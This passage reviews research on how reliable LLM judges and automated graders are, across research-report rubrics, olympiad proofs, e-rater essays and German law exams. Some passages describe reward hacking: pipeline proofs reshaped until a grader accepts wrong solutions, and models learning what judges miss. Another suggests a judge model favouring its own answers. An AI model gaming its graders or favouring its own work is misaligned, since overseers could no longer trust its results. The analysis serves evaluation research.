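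Other difficulties come from the rubrics. In one auditing task, a submission earns 2 points for being an Excel file named "Sample" and 5 points for "Overall formatting and style of the deliverable". A judge can check the file name with near certainty, but two auditors could easily disagree about the formatting.

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) presented the grader as an experimental service that was less reliable than experts and did not replace them. OpenAI no longer accepts grading requests, according to *GDPval*, a page in the documentation of the evaluation toolkit EvalScope. The rubrics and the human professionals' work are public, so anyone can set up their own judge, but the page calls the result a rough, unofficial estimate. The 65.7% figure does not apply to such a judge, and developers who use different judges cannot safely compare their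 scores.

### Yes-or-no verdicts and partial credit

Long research reports often only partly meet a criterion. For example, a report asked to compare the five-year costs of two options may give the figure for only one. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a judge should be able to give half marks in such cases. Their benchmark has 101 research questions on subjects from history to consumer advice, with 2,593 criteria. The "experts" who wrote them had strong science or engineering backgrounds and worked on subjects they knew, but were not necessarily specialists.

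Nine annotators graded 303 reports by research agents from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. Both the annotators and the model judges marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. For the yes-or-no results, the team counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". The ranges in the table span the results for the three agents' reports.

| Judge | Macro F1, yes or no | Macro F1, with partial credit |
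|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.717–0.732 | 0.538–0.553 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.718–0.742 | 0.527–0.532 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.721–0.760 | 0.557–0.567 |

Partial credit lowers agreement because it adds a second borderline. Graders choosing between yes and no only have to agree on what counts as enough, but with three verdicts they must also agree on what separates partial credit from none. If an annotator gives the cost comparison half marks and the judge gives it none, they disagree under the three-way scheme but agree once "partially" and "not satisfied" are merged. Merging verdicts cannot create a disagreement, so raw agreement could only stay the same or rise.

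Adding a third verdict also lowers the macro F1 expected by chance. Two graders who give the same mix of verdicts at random would score about one half with two options and one third with three, which accounts for much of the drop of nearly 20 points. On a scale where chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, the average is still lower with partial credit, at 0.32 compared with 0.46 for yes or no.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell good work from bad. Their agreement figures do not settle this, because macro F1 counts every disagreement equally. When a judge gives half marks and the annotator gives none, the score is off by half the criterion's weight, whereas a wrong yes or no puts it off by the full weight. Partial credit could therefore produce more disagreements but a more accurate total, so a weighted kappa or the average error in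 the total would be a better test. Removing partial credit lowered the three agents' scores by 6 to 8 points but did not change their order. Gemini's agent, for example, scored 67.7% with partial credit and 61.5% without.

Splitting the criterion is often the better solution. "Gives the five-year cost of option A" and "gives the five-year cost of option B" can each be marked yes or no, and a report that gives only one of these costs earns half the marks without anyone having to define "partially". PRBench required each criterion to contain only one requirement. Splitting works less well for qualities such as the strength of an argument, which have no natural parts.

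The wording of criteria also affects agreement. Adding short examples to a criterion raised yes-or-no agreement by 1 to 3 points. When a language model rewrote the criteria with extra qualifiers and examples, agreement fell from between 0.72 and 0.76 to between 0.51 and 0.56, not far above chance. Sharma and colleagues think the rewriting shifted the meaning and emphasis. If so, a judge may have answered a somewhat different question from the annotators, and the drop would be weak evidence about its ability to grade.

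Sharma and colleagues reported that, even with the original wording, the best human agreement was 12 to 17 points higher than the judges'.

### RuVerBench: which humans does the judge match?

Peng and colleagues used only yes-or-no verdicts for RuVerBench, their set of labelled criteria for research reports and coding agents. They tried out several professional annotation teams and hired the most accurate one in each field. The hired team and an internal group then separately labelled everything. The guidelines required positive evidence for a pass, so an agent's plan to run tests, for example, did not count as having run them.

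The best judges came close to the average of the two groups, but the groups differed. The table gives balanced accuracy against the final labels.

| Grader | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Hired annotators | 95.4% | 94.8% |
| Internal annotators | 93.6% | 86.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |

On coding records, GPT-5.4 was more accurate than the internal group but less accurate than the hired group by more than five points, so whether it matches human accuracy depends on the group used for comparison. Its score is also uncertain by about three points in either direction, because half of the balanced accuracy depends on just the 145 of 843 coding criteria whose correct verdict was a fail.

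The three models in the table have similar scores but grade differently. On coding records, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional steps as compulsory, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was lenient and accepted near matches, while Claude Opus 4.7 was strict about facts and formatting. Replacing one of these judges with another may therefore change overall accuracy only slightly but substantially change which submissions lose marks.

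Peng and colleagues found that the three models' sets of errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records. If overlap means shared errors as a proportion of all the errors that either of two judges made, entirely independent errors would overlap by roughly 4% and 7%. The models therefore share more errors than chance would produce, but each also makes many errors of its own, which a panel could outvote. Rao and Callison-Burch found that language models repeated 96% of another judge's most confident errors, but this figure isn't directly comparable. The most confident errors are the most likely to have a cause that other models share, such as a doubtful label, whereas the overlap in RuVerBench includes every error.

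### Batching, prompts and votes

Grading an average coding record in RuVerBench on 20 criteria, one at a time, requires about a million input tokens. Putting five criteria in each request reduces this to about 200,000 but causes the large loss of accuracy already described. Batching made little consistent difference to accuracy on research reports, which average 7,100 tokens. Peng and colleagues attribute the losses on coding records to scattered evidence. To check whether an agent used its tools correctly, a judge may have to follow dozens of calls, failures and repairs, and in a batch it has to do this for several criteria at once.

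These losses may not apply to agentic judges. The MBABench-2.0 judge graded all its criteria in one conversation and was still accurate, but it could look up cells again. The RuVerBench judges had to answer every question in a batch from one reading.

Peng and colleagues also tried a flexible prompt, which told the judge to accept equivalent wording, and a strict one, which required explicit and complete evidence. On research reports, neither changed any model's score by more than four points. On coding records, the strict prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 8.5 but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to wording, but Kimi K2.6 does not fit this pattern because it was the strongest of the six models in this test. A strict prompt may simply help judges that are too lenient and harm those that are already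 strict.

The exact figures are uncertain because this experiment used only a fifth of the benchmark. If that sample had the same mix as the whole, it contained only about 29 coding criteria that deserved a fail, and changing the verdict on one of them would move a model's score by nearly two points. Anyone adopting a new prompt should test it on their own expert-marked submissions before relying on gains of this size.

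Majority voting was a safer but limited improvement. It raised accuracy slightly on research reports and more on coding records, and three to five votes were enough for most of the gain.

### Faults that no criterion mentions

In PRBench, ResearchRubrics and RuVerBench, people and model judges grade against the same list of criteria, so their agreement doesn't show whether the list covers everything important. For example, an answer to a legal question could meet every criterion but overlook a filing deadline that is about to expire. If no criterion concerns the deadline, a lawyer and a model judge must both pass every item, and they agree perfectly even though the client could lose the case by missing the deadline.

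Reviewing a rubric may not reveal such a gap. Akyürek and colleagues had independent experts approve or reject each finished criterion, and report 93.9% agreement on validity. This review gives little evidence about whether any criteria are missing. Rubric writers were supposed to cover every aspect of a perfect answer and could add negative criteria for likely mistakes, but a model can make a mistake that nobody expected.

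ResearchRubrics gives some idea of how much an evaluation depends on what the rubric's writers think to include. Many of its criteria cover things a well-informed reader would expect even though the question does not ask for them, such as the side effects of a medical treatment. Together with criteria about combining information from several sources, these account for 45% to 50% of the research agents' failures. If the writers had not thought of these criteria, the agents would have scored higher, and the judges might have agreed with the annotators just as well.

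GDPval's experts compared whole pieces of work, so they could reject a model's spreadsheet for a fault that the task's rubric did not cover. The automated grader, which worked from that rubric, might miss the fault. Some of its disagreement with experts may therefore come from gaps in the rubrics rather than from misreading the work. The experts also wrote down the reasons for their choices, so researchers could check how often the deciding fault was missing from the rubric.

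## Olympiad proofs: natural mistakes and planted errors

A proof leaves less room for disagreement than legal advice does, because each step either follows from the earlier ones or does not. Proofs are still hard to judge, since one false line invalidates everything that depends on it, and a judge that overlooks that line may give full marks to a proof that deserves none. Many problems also ask only for a proof, so there is no final answer to check.

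Partial credit also makes proofs harder to grade. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, graders mark each solution from 0 to 7, using a scheme that lists the points for each partial result. Luong, Hwang and colleagues note in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) that most solutions receive either 5 to 7 points or 0 to 2, and that graders are usually consistent. But the mark for an unfinished proof depends on which partial results the scheme happens to reward.

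Mathematicians agree fairly well on research-level proofs too. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) contains 77 problems collected from research mathematicians, who graded models' answers from 0 (no progress) to 3 (complete solution). When other mathematicians regraded a small subset, agreement on this score was about 90%. Agreement was less consistent on eight yes-or-no marks for things such as logical errors and useful insights. Yes-or-no verdicts raised agreement on research reports, but they do not help much when graders must judge whether an idea is "useful".

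### ProofAutoGrader

Luong and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a judge called ProofAutoGrader by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro the problem, the submission, a reference solution and grading guidelines for that problem. The judge can give only four marks: 7 for a correct proof, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for substantial progress that the guidelines mention, and 0 for anything else. The experts could use every mark from 0 to 7.

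The test problems came from IMO-ProofBench, a set of 30 basic and 30 advanced problems. Luong and colleagues compared the judge's average mark for each of 14 public models with the experts' average. The correlation was 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. For 170 internal systems that Google had developed while preparing for the 2025 IMO, the correlation on the advanced problems was 0.87.

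They also compared the two sets of marks on all 840 solutions by the public models. The most common disagreements were over whether a bad proof was "incorrect" or "partial", a difference of about a point. Some errors were much larger. In one proof, a model proved that $A \ge B$ and $A \ge C$, then concluded that $B \ge C$. This does not follow, since $A$ could be 5, $B$ 2 and $C$ 3. The expert gave the proof 0, but the judge accepted the step.

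The judge can also be too harsh. One geometry proof used an approach that the guidelines did not cover and omitted a condition from its main lemma. The judge gave the proof 0 out of 7. The expert gave it 6 because the lemma, though false as written, was easy to repair.

### Why averages hide errors on single proofs

A correlation of 0.93 between average marks is compatible with large errors on single proofs, because many of these errors cancel out over 30 problems. Suppose the judge's error on one proof has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ points and is independent of its other errors. If the systems' true average marks have a standard deviation of $s$, and each average covers $m$ problems, the correlation is about

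$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + \sigma^2/m}}.$$

$s$ is about 1.2 points out of 7 on the advanced problems, based on the experts' published scores. With $m = 30$, a judge with $\sigma = 2.5$ would still have a correlation of about 0.93.

The correlation also depends on which systems are compared. Google's own IMO model scored 65.7% on the advanced problems, and the next system scored 37.6%. Without Google's model, the same hypothetical judge would reach a correlation of only about 0.84. The 170 internal systems may have been closer together in quality, which could explain their lower correlation even if the judge was just as accurate on their work.

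Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, measured ProofAutoGrader's errors on single proofs. They took 1,000 solutions to the advanced problems, all marked by Google's experts, and sorted the marks into four categories: 0, 1 to 3, 4 to 6, and 7. ProofAutoGrader chose the same category as the expert 59.4% of the time. Merging the two lowest categories raises this to 73.5%, so about a third of the disagreements were about whether a proof deserved 0 or a mark from 1 to 3.

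In most of the remaining errors, the judge graded too high. It gave 6 or 7 to 31.7% of the proofs that experts had marked 5 or lower, and it gave 5 or lower to 6.2% of the proofs that experts had marked 6 or 7. At these rates, if 20 of 100 proofs deserved at least 6, the judge would give at least 6 to about 19 of them and to about 25 of the other 80, so most of its high grades would be undeserved. Google had balanced the set so that each category was about equally common. A more typical set might contain more proofs that are very poor and fewer near misses, which could make undeserved high grades rarer.

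Luong and colleagues recommend using ProofAutoGrader alongside human checking when the mark for an individual proof matters. The figures from Dang and colleagues support this advice.

### Planting an error

Experts have to find natural mistakes before a judge can be tested on them, and researchers cannot control which kinds occur. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead planted errors in the reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). For each of 48 submissions, they chose a target mark at random and inserted errors that should reduce the score to that mark under the marking scheme. An error in a fundamental step lost more points because later steps depended on it. Logical gaps and misapplied theorems were the most common errors, and a few submissions were error-free.

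One example comes from the first USAMO problem, and the team also used it to show a model how to plant errors. The problem is to prove that, given positive integers $k$ and $d$, all digits of $n^k$ in base $2n$ are greater than $d$ for every sufficiently large odd $n$. For instance, with $k = 2$, $d = 1$ and $n = 5$, $n^k$ is 25 in base 10, and both digits are greater than 1.

The reference proof shows that $n > 2^{k-1}(d+1)$ is large enough. Counting positions from the right and starting at 0, the digit in position $i$ is

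$$a_i = \left\lfloor \frac{n^{k-i} \bmod 2^{i+1}n}{2^i} \right\rfloor.$$

For $i$ from 0 to $k-1$, both $n^{k-i}$ and $2^{i+1}n$ are multiples of $n$, so the remainder in the numerator is also a multiple of $n$. It cannot be zero, because $n^{k-i}$ is odd and $2^{i+1}n$ is even, so it is at least $n$. Since $n/2^i$ is greater than $d+1$, each of these digits is greater than $d$.

This covers positions 0 to $k-1$. The reference proof also includes the fact that $n^k < (2n)^k$, so the number has no further digits. The altered version omits that fact and is otherwise almost identical. Under the marking scheme it loses the one point for "Finishing" and scores 6 out of 7. Every remaining statement is true, and a mathematician could supply the missing fact in seconds. To give the right mark, a judge has to notice the omission and not fill it in.

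### Twenty judges and two experts

Two experts marked all 48 submissions independently and then settled their disagreements. Before that discussion, they had given the same mark to 58% of submissions and were within one point on 85%. Their quadratic weighted kappa was 0.76.

Ospanov and colleagues tested 20 judges, counting a model with and without extended reasoning as separate judges. None reached 0.76. The table gives results for eight of them. Each mark is the rounded average of 16 gradings, and a positive bias means the judge's marks were too high.

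| Judge | Kappa, with reference and scheme | Kappa, without | Bias, with reference and scheme | Bias, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning | 0.69 | 0.42 | −0.67 | −1.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | 0.43 | +0.44 | −0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 0.65 | 0.52 | +0.23 | −0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 0.59 | 0.48 | +0.98 | −0.63 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.49 | 0.39 | +1.33 | +1.56 |
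| GPT-5 mini | 0.43 | 0.53 | +1.50 | −0.08 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.32 | 0.48 | +1.83 | −0.10 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.31 | 0.43 | +1.92 | −0.92 |

The difference between 0.69 and 0.76 could be due to chance in a sample of 48. Other measures separate the judges from the experts more clearly. The experts' marks differed from each other by 0.62 points on average, while even the closest judge's marks differed from the agreed mark by 1.23 points.

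The experts' kappa may in fact be too low. With quadratic weights, kappa depends only on the mean squared difference between two graders and on the mean and spread of their marks:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared difference}}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + (\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2}.$$

The judges' results imply that the agreed marks have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. If each expert's marks had a similar spread, the root-mean-square difference of 1.09 points between experts would give a kappa of about 0.88, close to their reported correlation of 0.89. The team may have calculated kappa differently, for example separately for each problem. Either way, the experts were probably further ahead than the two headline figures suggest.

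The newest of these judges dates from April 2026. The study did not include GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5.1, which judged the MBABench-2.0 spreadsheets, so its results may understate what current models can do.

### When a marking scheme makes a judge worse

A judge given no reference solution or marking scheme has to work out how the problem can be solved and estimate how many marks partial progress is worth. The best kappa without them was 0.53. Providing them raised kappa by an average of 0.06 when each judge took a majority vote over 16 gradings.

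However, some judges did worse with the extra material. The experts gave 0 to one flawed solution to the sixth problem. Without the scheme, Kimi K2.5 listed six major faults in the solution, including a misunderstanding of the graph that the proof relies on, and gave it an average mark of 0.69. With the scheme, Kimi gave it full marks on all 16 attempts and called the same graph "a viable reformulation".

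Ospanov and colleagues argue that the scheme divides one hard question into several easier ones, which weaker judges answer separately. A wrong proof may mention the right theorem in the right place, so a judge that looks for each item on the list will find that theorem. GPT-5 mini gave one step partial credit after writing that it depended on a definition the model had just rejected. PaperBench has a similar weakness because its rubrics do not specify which criteria depend on which others.

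The team describes this as a problem with smaller models, but the table shows Gemini 3 Pro overmarking by more than a point with the scheme. Another flawed solution to the cupcake problem was also worth 0. Gemini deducted points for its faulty definition but gave full credit for the two steps that relied on it. Gemini's 16 marks for this solution averaged 5.25. A scheme could address this with an explicit rule that later points are unavailable if the definition is wrong. According to Ospanov and colleagues, the 2026 USAMO scheme they consulted includes overarching deductions of this kind.

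### Arguing for every possible mark

Repeating the grading could not have corrected this error, because Gemini made it consistently. Its 16 attempts agreed on 38 of the 48 submissions. Ospanov and colleagues therefore tried to make the judge consider marks it would not normally propose. Their method, MABGrader, treats the choice of a mark as a "multi-armed bandit", the problem of a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines without spending too many coins on the others.

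The eight possible marks play the role of the machines. The model first writes the best defence it can of each mark from 0 to 7. The same model, with a different prompt, then rates one defence at a time for fairness, and the program converts the rating to a number between 0 and 1. After each defence has received one rating, the program chooses which mark $g$ to examine next by finding the largest value of

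$$\hat\mu_g + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_g}}.$$

Here $\hat\mu_g$ is the average rating so far, $N_g$ is the number of ratings, $t$ is the current round and $c$ is a constant, set to 0.25. The second term favours marks with few ratings. In round 12, for example, a mark with an average of 0.75 from four ratings has a value of 1.03, while one with a single rating of 0.5 has a value of 1.06, so the program picks the second mark for the next rating. The process stops after 16 ratings.

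| Judge model | Kappa, majority of 16 ordinary gradings | Kappa, MABGrader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Ospanov and colleagues report that MABGrader achieves an average relative gain of 26.4% over ProofGrader, an earlier grading prompt. The gain is zero for DeepSeek, the strongest of the four judges, and averaging DeepSeek's ordinary marks gives a higher kappa (0.69) than MABGrader. The method is most useful for judges that strongly tend to overmark. MABGrader chose the correct mark of 0 for the cupcake proof that Gemini had overmarked, because the defence of 0 included the point that a valid theorem earns nothing when applied to the wrong graph.

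The defences seem to matter more than the bandit algorithm, which mainly saves computation. With Qwen3.5-27B, rating every defence five times (40 ratings in all) gave a kappa of 0.56, while the algorithm reached 0.57 with 16 ratings.

Part of the gain may also come from MABGrader's tie-breaking rule, which selects the lower mark. On one submission that the experts marked 5, Gemini gave 7 on every ordinary attempt because it treated an algebraic error as a typo. MABGrader rated the defences of 5 and 7 equally, so it chose 5. The rule helps on a test where judges are usually too generous, but it could make an already strict judge less accurate. The team also chose $c$ using the same 48 submissions, so the results may be slightly optimistic.

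### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

A model's own error is often one convenient assumption in an otherwise reasonable argument. Schmitt and colleagues found that models state such assumptions confidently, for example by calling them "well-known", and that different models sometimes make the same one. A planted error can resemble these natural errors quite closely.

Other natural failures affect the whole proof. One IMO-ProofBench problem asks for every function that satisfies a certain equation. OpenAI's o3 considered only functions of the form $g(x) = ax + b$, found the correct answer, $g(x) = 5x$, and declared it the only one. A solution made by altering a reference proof is unlikely to fail in this way. It is also unlikely to use a sound but unexpected method, so a test built from altered proofs would not reveal the harsh grading that ProofAutoGrader gave the unusual geometry proof.

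Planted errors may be harder to detect than natural ones. Ospanov and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-27B on ProofBench, a separate collection of model-written proofs with expert marks. Given a reference and marking scheme, the model reached a kappa of 0.80 on ProofBench, compared with about 0.3 on the planted errors. A wider spread of marks can raise kappa, but the model's root-mean-square error was also smaller on ProofBench, at 1.8 points instead of 3.0. The proofs with planted errors follow the reference closely, so they probably match the marking scheme better than most natural failures do. Differences between the problems could also explain some of the gap.

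The team then had Claude Opus 4.6 plant errors in 200 more proofs and trained two small judges on them. On ProofBench, training raised the kappa of Qwen3.5-9B from 0.70 to 0.79, and that of the 27B model from 0.80 to 0.81. Ospanov and colleagues conclude that skill at finding planted errors transfers to natural mistakes. But the smaller model's marks were on average 1.11 points too high before training and only 0.15 too high after it. The model may have learned mostly to be stricter, which would improve its marks without making it better at finding errors.

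### Proofs written to satisfy a grader

Some systems solve hard problems by having one copy of a model write a proof and a second copy criticise it, over many rounds. Each revision removes whatever the second copy criticised, so the final proof is neither a natural attempt nor a deliberate trick. The proof can settle into a wrong form that both copies accept, which Dang and colleagues call a "cognitive well".

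A pipeline by Huang and Yang used Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 30 advanced IMO-ProofBench problems. On 28 of them, its internal grader gave the solution 7 out of 7 five times, but most of these solutions were completely wrong. Experts gave the pipeline 24.8% overall. Five perfect marks were very weak evidence that a proof was correct, because all five came from a grader whose objections had shaped the proof.

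Dang and colleagues attribute these passes to a loophole in the grader's prompt and compare them to reward hacking. When they ran the pipeline once themselves and checked the output with ProofAutoGrader, they found only one false pass, though they acknowledge that this check would not reveal every false pass. The text that passed stated explicitly that it was not a complete solution. Presumably the grader had checked only whether the stated results were valid, not whether they solved the problem.

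They suggest treating a gap between automatic and expert marks as a possible sign of such reward hacking. Blind expert marks for their own pipeline stayed close to ProofAutoGrader's, which they take as a good sign. A gap alone is weak evidence, since ProofAutoGrader also gives overly high marks to many proofs that no grader has influenced. Comparing the gap for a model's first drafts with the gap for its final versions would be more informative. If the gap grows during revision, the model is probably learning what the grader misses. Models can also learn this on a larger scale when developers train them against a judge.

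Dang and colleagues used a stricter internal grader for their own pipeline. It matched the expert's category on only 28.1% of the 1,000 marked proofs, barely better than guessing, but it passed just 17.2% of the faulty ones. A version that also received three earlier attempts at the problem was more accurate, matching the expert's category 49.8% of the time, but it passed 26.9% of the faulty proofs. The stricter grader still worked better in the pipeline, where wrongly failing a proof only adds another round of work but wrongly passing one can end the search with a wrong proof.

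A formal proof, written in a language such as Lean, does not need a model to judge it, because a small program checks every step. Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the original problem, since the program would also accept a valid proof of a different theorem.

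## Examination answers: essay scoring, law exams and the value of a marking scheme

Automated marking of examination essays and attempts to mislead it both predate language models. Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE test for applicants to graduate schools, developed an early scoring program called e-rater. It measures features of an essay, such as its organisation, grammar and vocabulary, and combines them using the weights that best reproduce human readers' marks on earlier essays. It cannot check whether an argument makes sense, so a writer who knows the features can supply them without writing a good essay.

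### Essays written to mislead e-rater

Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001), in *Stumping E-Rater*, invited writing experts to exploit this weakness. They told participants how e-rater works, including cue words it detects, and asked them to write two essays for each of two GRE questions, one that would score higher than it deserved and one that would score lower. Twenty-seven people, including students, linguistics professors and ETS staff, submitted 63 essays. Two trained readers, who did not know what each writer intended, marked the essays on the GRE's six-point scale, and the team compared the readers' average with e-rater's score.

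The writers found it much easier to get scores that were too high than scores that were too low. *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) reports that e-rater scored above the readers on 26 of the 30 essays meant to score too high, but below them on only 10 of the 24 meant to score too low. Some of these differences were only half a point, and the writers achieved a difference of at least one point with 20 of the 30 essays and 6 of the 24. The largest gains came from repeating the same paragraphs, with or without small changes. Other writers succeeded with rambling or illogical essays that used relevant words and complex sentences.

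On these essays, the two readers' marks correlated at 0.82 with each other, but e-rater's correlated at only 0.42 with one reader's and 0.37 with the other's. In a later ETS study of ordinary GRE essays, e-rater's scores correlated at 0.76 to 0.80 with a reader's marks, about the same as a second reader's. The two studies used different versions of e-rater, so the comparison is rough, but a program that matched a second reader on ordinary essays could probably still fail badly on misleading ones.

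Powers and colleagues concluded that e-rater might give inaccurate results as the only marker in a high-stakes test. ETS later added filters that send repetitive essays to human readers. In the GRE, it uses e-rater only as a check on human marking. One person marks each essay, and a second person marks it too if e-rater's score differs too much from the first. The final mark comes only from people, so an essay that misleads e-rater alone gains nothing. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) reports that e-rater still gave its top mark to 16 of 38 computer-generated nonsense essays on a practice version of the GRE.

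### Grading German legal cases

A language model can follow an argument, so it should be harder to fool with repetition and long words. It still has to apply the examiners' standard for a good argument, which German law schools define unusually precisely. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested model judges on exam cases in which a student receives a set of facts and writes a full legal solution.

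The solution must reach each conclusion in four steps. Suppose Anna sells Ben her bicycle but rides away on it before handing it over, and the question is whether this is theft. The student first states the condition to be examined, which is that the bicycle must belong to someone else. The second step defines "belonging to someone else", and the third applies the definition to the facts. In German law, ownership of a movable object normally passes when the seller hands it over, not when the parties agree on the sale, so Anna still owned the bicycle. The fourth step states the result, which is that she did not commit theft. A student who wrote only "no theft" would have the right answer but would have left out the first three steps.

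Most of the rubric follows these steps. It has ten criteria worth 100 points in total.

| What the criteria assess | Points |
|---|---|
| Finding the legal issues and the right statutes | 20 |
| Definitions and legal knowledge | 15 |
| Applying the law to the facts, with most depth on the hard issues | 25 |
| Correct results | 20 |
| Following the four-step method throughout | 10 |
| Organisation, language and citation | 10 |

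The judge also receives a reference solution, but it must give comparable credit for other defensible solutions. It may not award points for legal keywords that the student neither defines nor applies. This rule would have helped against some of the essays that misled e-rater. If a student makes an early mistake, the judge marks the later steps as if the mistaken result were correct, so that the student does not lose marks twice for one error. In the Olympiad proofs, however, steps that relied on a faulty definition earned no marks, so a marking scheme has to state which convention applies.

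### The judge and three human reviewers

Marks for the same law exam can vary a great deal between graders. In an earlier German study that Nagl and colleagues cite, 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' exams. The highest and lowest marks for an exam differed by an average of 6.5 points on a scale from 0 to 18.

Nagl and colleagues therefore compared their judge, GPT-5.4-mini, with three reviewers per solution. The test covered 15 cases, each with one solution by an unaided person, one by a person using AI and one by a language model. The reviewers used the same rubric as the judge and did not know how each solution had been produced.

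| Agreement with the reviewers' average mark | 30 solutions by people, with or without AI | 15 solutions by models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Average difference, out of 100 points | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Cohen's kappa for pass or fail | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The highest and lowest of the three reviewers' marks were 23.9 points apart on average, and Nagl and colleagues conclude that the judge falls within the range of human disagreement. A range is not directly comparable with an average difference, but if the reviewers' marks are roughly normally distributed, a range of 23.9 implies that a fourth reviewer would differ from the mean of the other three by about 13 points on average. By that standard, the judge did slightly better than a reviewer on people's solutions and about as well on models' solutions. Nagl and colleagues describe the reviewers as being at about the level of law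 students near their first state examination, so the result does not show how the judge compares with professional examiners.

A more formal test checks whether the judge could replace a particular reviewer. It compares how often each one's mark is closer to the other reviewers' marks. The judge wins if its rate is clearly no more than 15 percentage points below the reviewer's, and it passes the test if it wins against at least half of the reviewers. GPT-5.4-mini won against three of five reviewers on solutions written by people but against none on those written by models.

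The second result is partly due to the small sample. Each reviewer had marked only 7 to 11 of the models' solutions, so even a large advantage might not count as a win. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the other judges in the study, was closer than one reviewer on seven of nine solutions, but this did not count as a win. But GPT-5.4-mini was further away than another reviewer on ten of eleven solutions, which is unlikely to be chance alone. The pass on people's solutions is also uncertain, and Nagl and colleagues call it a promising direction, not an established result.

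### Three more runs and five more judges

Nagl and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini grade the solutions three more times. Its marks for the same model-written solution had a standard deviation of 3.45 points. The reviewers' range implies a standard deviation of about 14 points between reviewers, so the judge's repeated marks varied much less than marks from different reviewers. The judge's variation still matters near the pass mark of 50, because a solution whose marks averaged 52 would fail in more than a quarter of gradings.

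Averaging the three runs did not reliably bring the judge's scores closer to the reviewers'. On people's solutions, the standard deviation of the differences between the judge's scores and the reviewers' average was 13.4 points in the original run and 14.4 for the average of the three other runs. On models' solutions, it fell from 16.2 to 14.6. Most of the disagreement was therefore not random variation between runs, so averaging more runs could not remove it.

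The choice of judge mattered more. The table shows how far each judge's average mark was above or below the reviewers' average, and what share of the solutions by twelve AI systems each judge passed.

| Judge | Difference on people's solutions | Difference on models' solutions | AI solutions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0 | −0.5 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −2.1 | +1.4 | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.6 | +6.9 | 71% |
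| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +2.1 | +5.8 | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +6.8 | +18.2 | 74% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +8.7 | +16.7 | 88% |

Gemini and Qwen marked all answers generously, especially those written by AI systems. With Gemini as the judge, a comparison between people and AI systems would favour the AI systems by about 11 points.

All six judges ranked the twelve AI systems in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.92 between GPT-5.4-mini and the others. Nagl and colleagues take this as one sign that judges do not strongly favour their own company's models. But the correlation can stay high even if a judge scores one of the twelve systems very differently. GPT-5.4-mini, which was also one of the systems tested, placed itself only 0.3 points behind Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the other five judges placed it 12 to 25 points behind. It also ranked itself above DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while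 the other five ranked it below. This pattern is consistent with favouritism towards its own work, though there were only 15 solutions per system.

### Removing the marking scheme

The BenGER judges still differed when given a detailed rubric and a reference solution. Lin (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about cheap judges in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*. Lin's system uses an expensive model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only once per exam, to read the published exam papers and marking guides and extract each question, the official answer and any criteria with their levels of credit. Cheaper models then do all the grading.

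Lin tested this on 24 open questions from Taiwanese national examinations, including short answers, essays and descriptions of drawings. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, wrote six sets of answers. The same six configurations then graded every set three times. The variance in the scores had three sources.

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between answers | 95.6% |
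| Differences in the judges' average strictness | 0.2% |
| Judges differing over particular answers | 4.3% |

The 0.2% figure covers only overall strictness, so a judge that is too harsh on half of the answers and equally generous to the other half would not increase it. The share for answers also includes differences between easy and hard questions, which makes the judges' share look smaller. Still, the judges gave very similar marks, as did six configurations of two more expensive models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

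Lin removed parts of the marking scheme for 12 of the questions and had the same judges grade the same answers again, to find out which part mattered. Lin measured reliability as the share of variance in scores that reflects differences between answers rather than between judges. Reliability was 0.880 with the full scheme and practically unchanged, at 0.888, when the judges had the official answer but not the criteria. With neither, it fell to 0.628, and the average score rose by about 7% of full marks.

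How much the judges' marking suffered without the official answer depended on whether they could work out the answer themselves. On a mathematics question, they still separated good answers from bad ones as well as before. On questions that required the official answer, the differences between the writers' scores shrank to about a third of their former size. More reasoning effort brought judges closer to the original marks when the official answer was missing, but made almost no difference when they had the full scheme.

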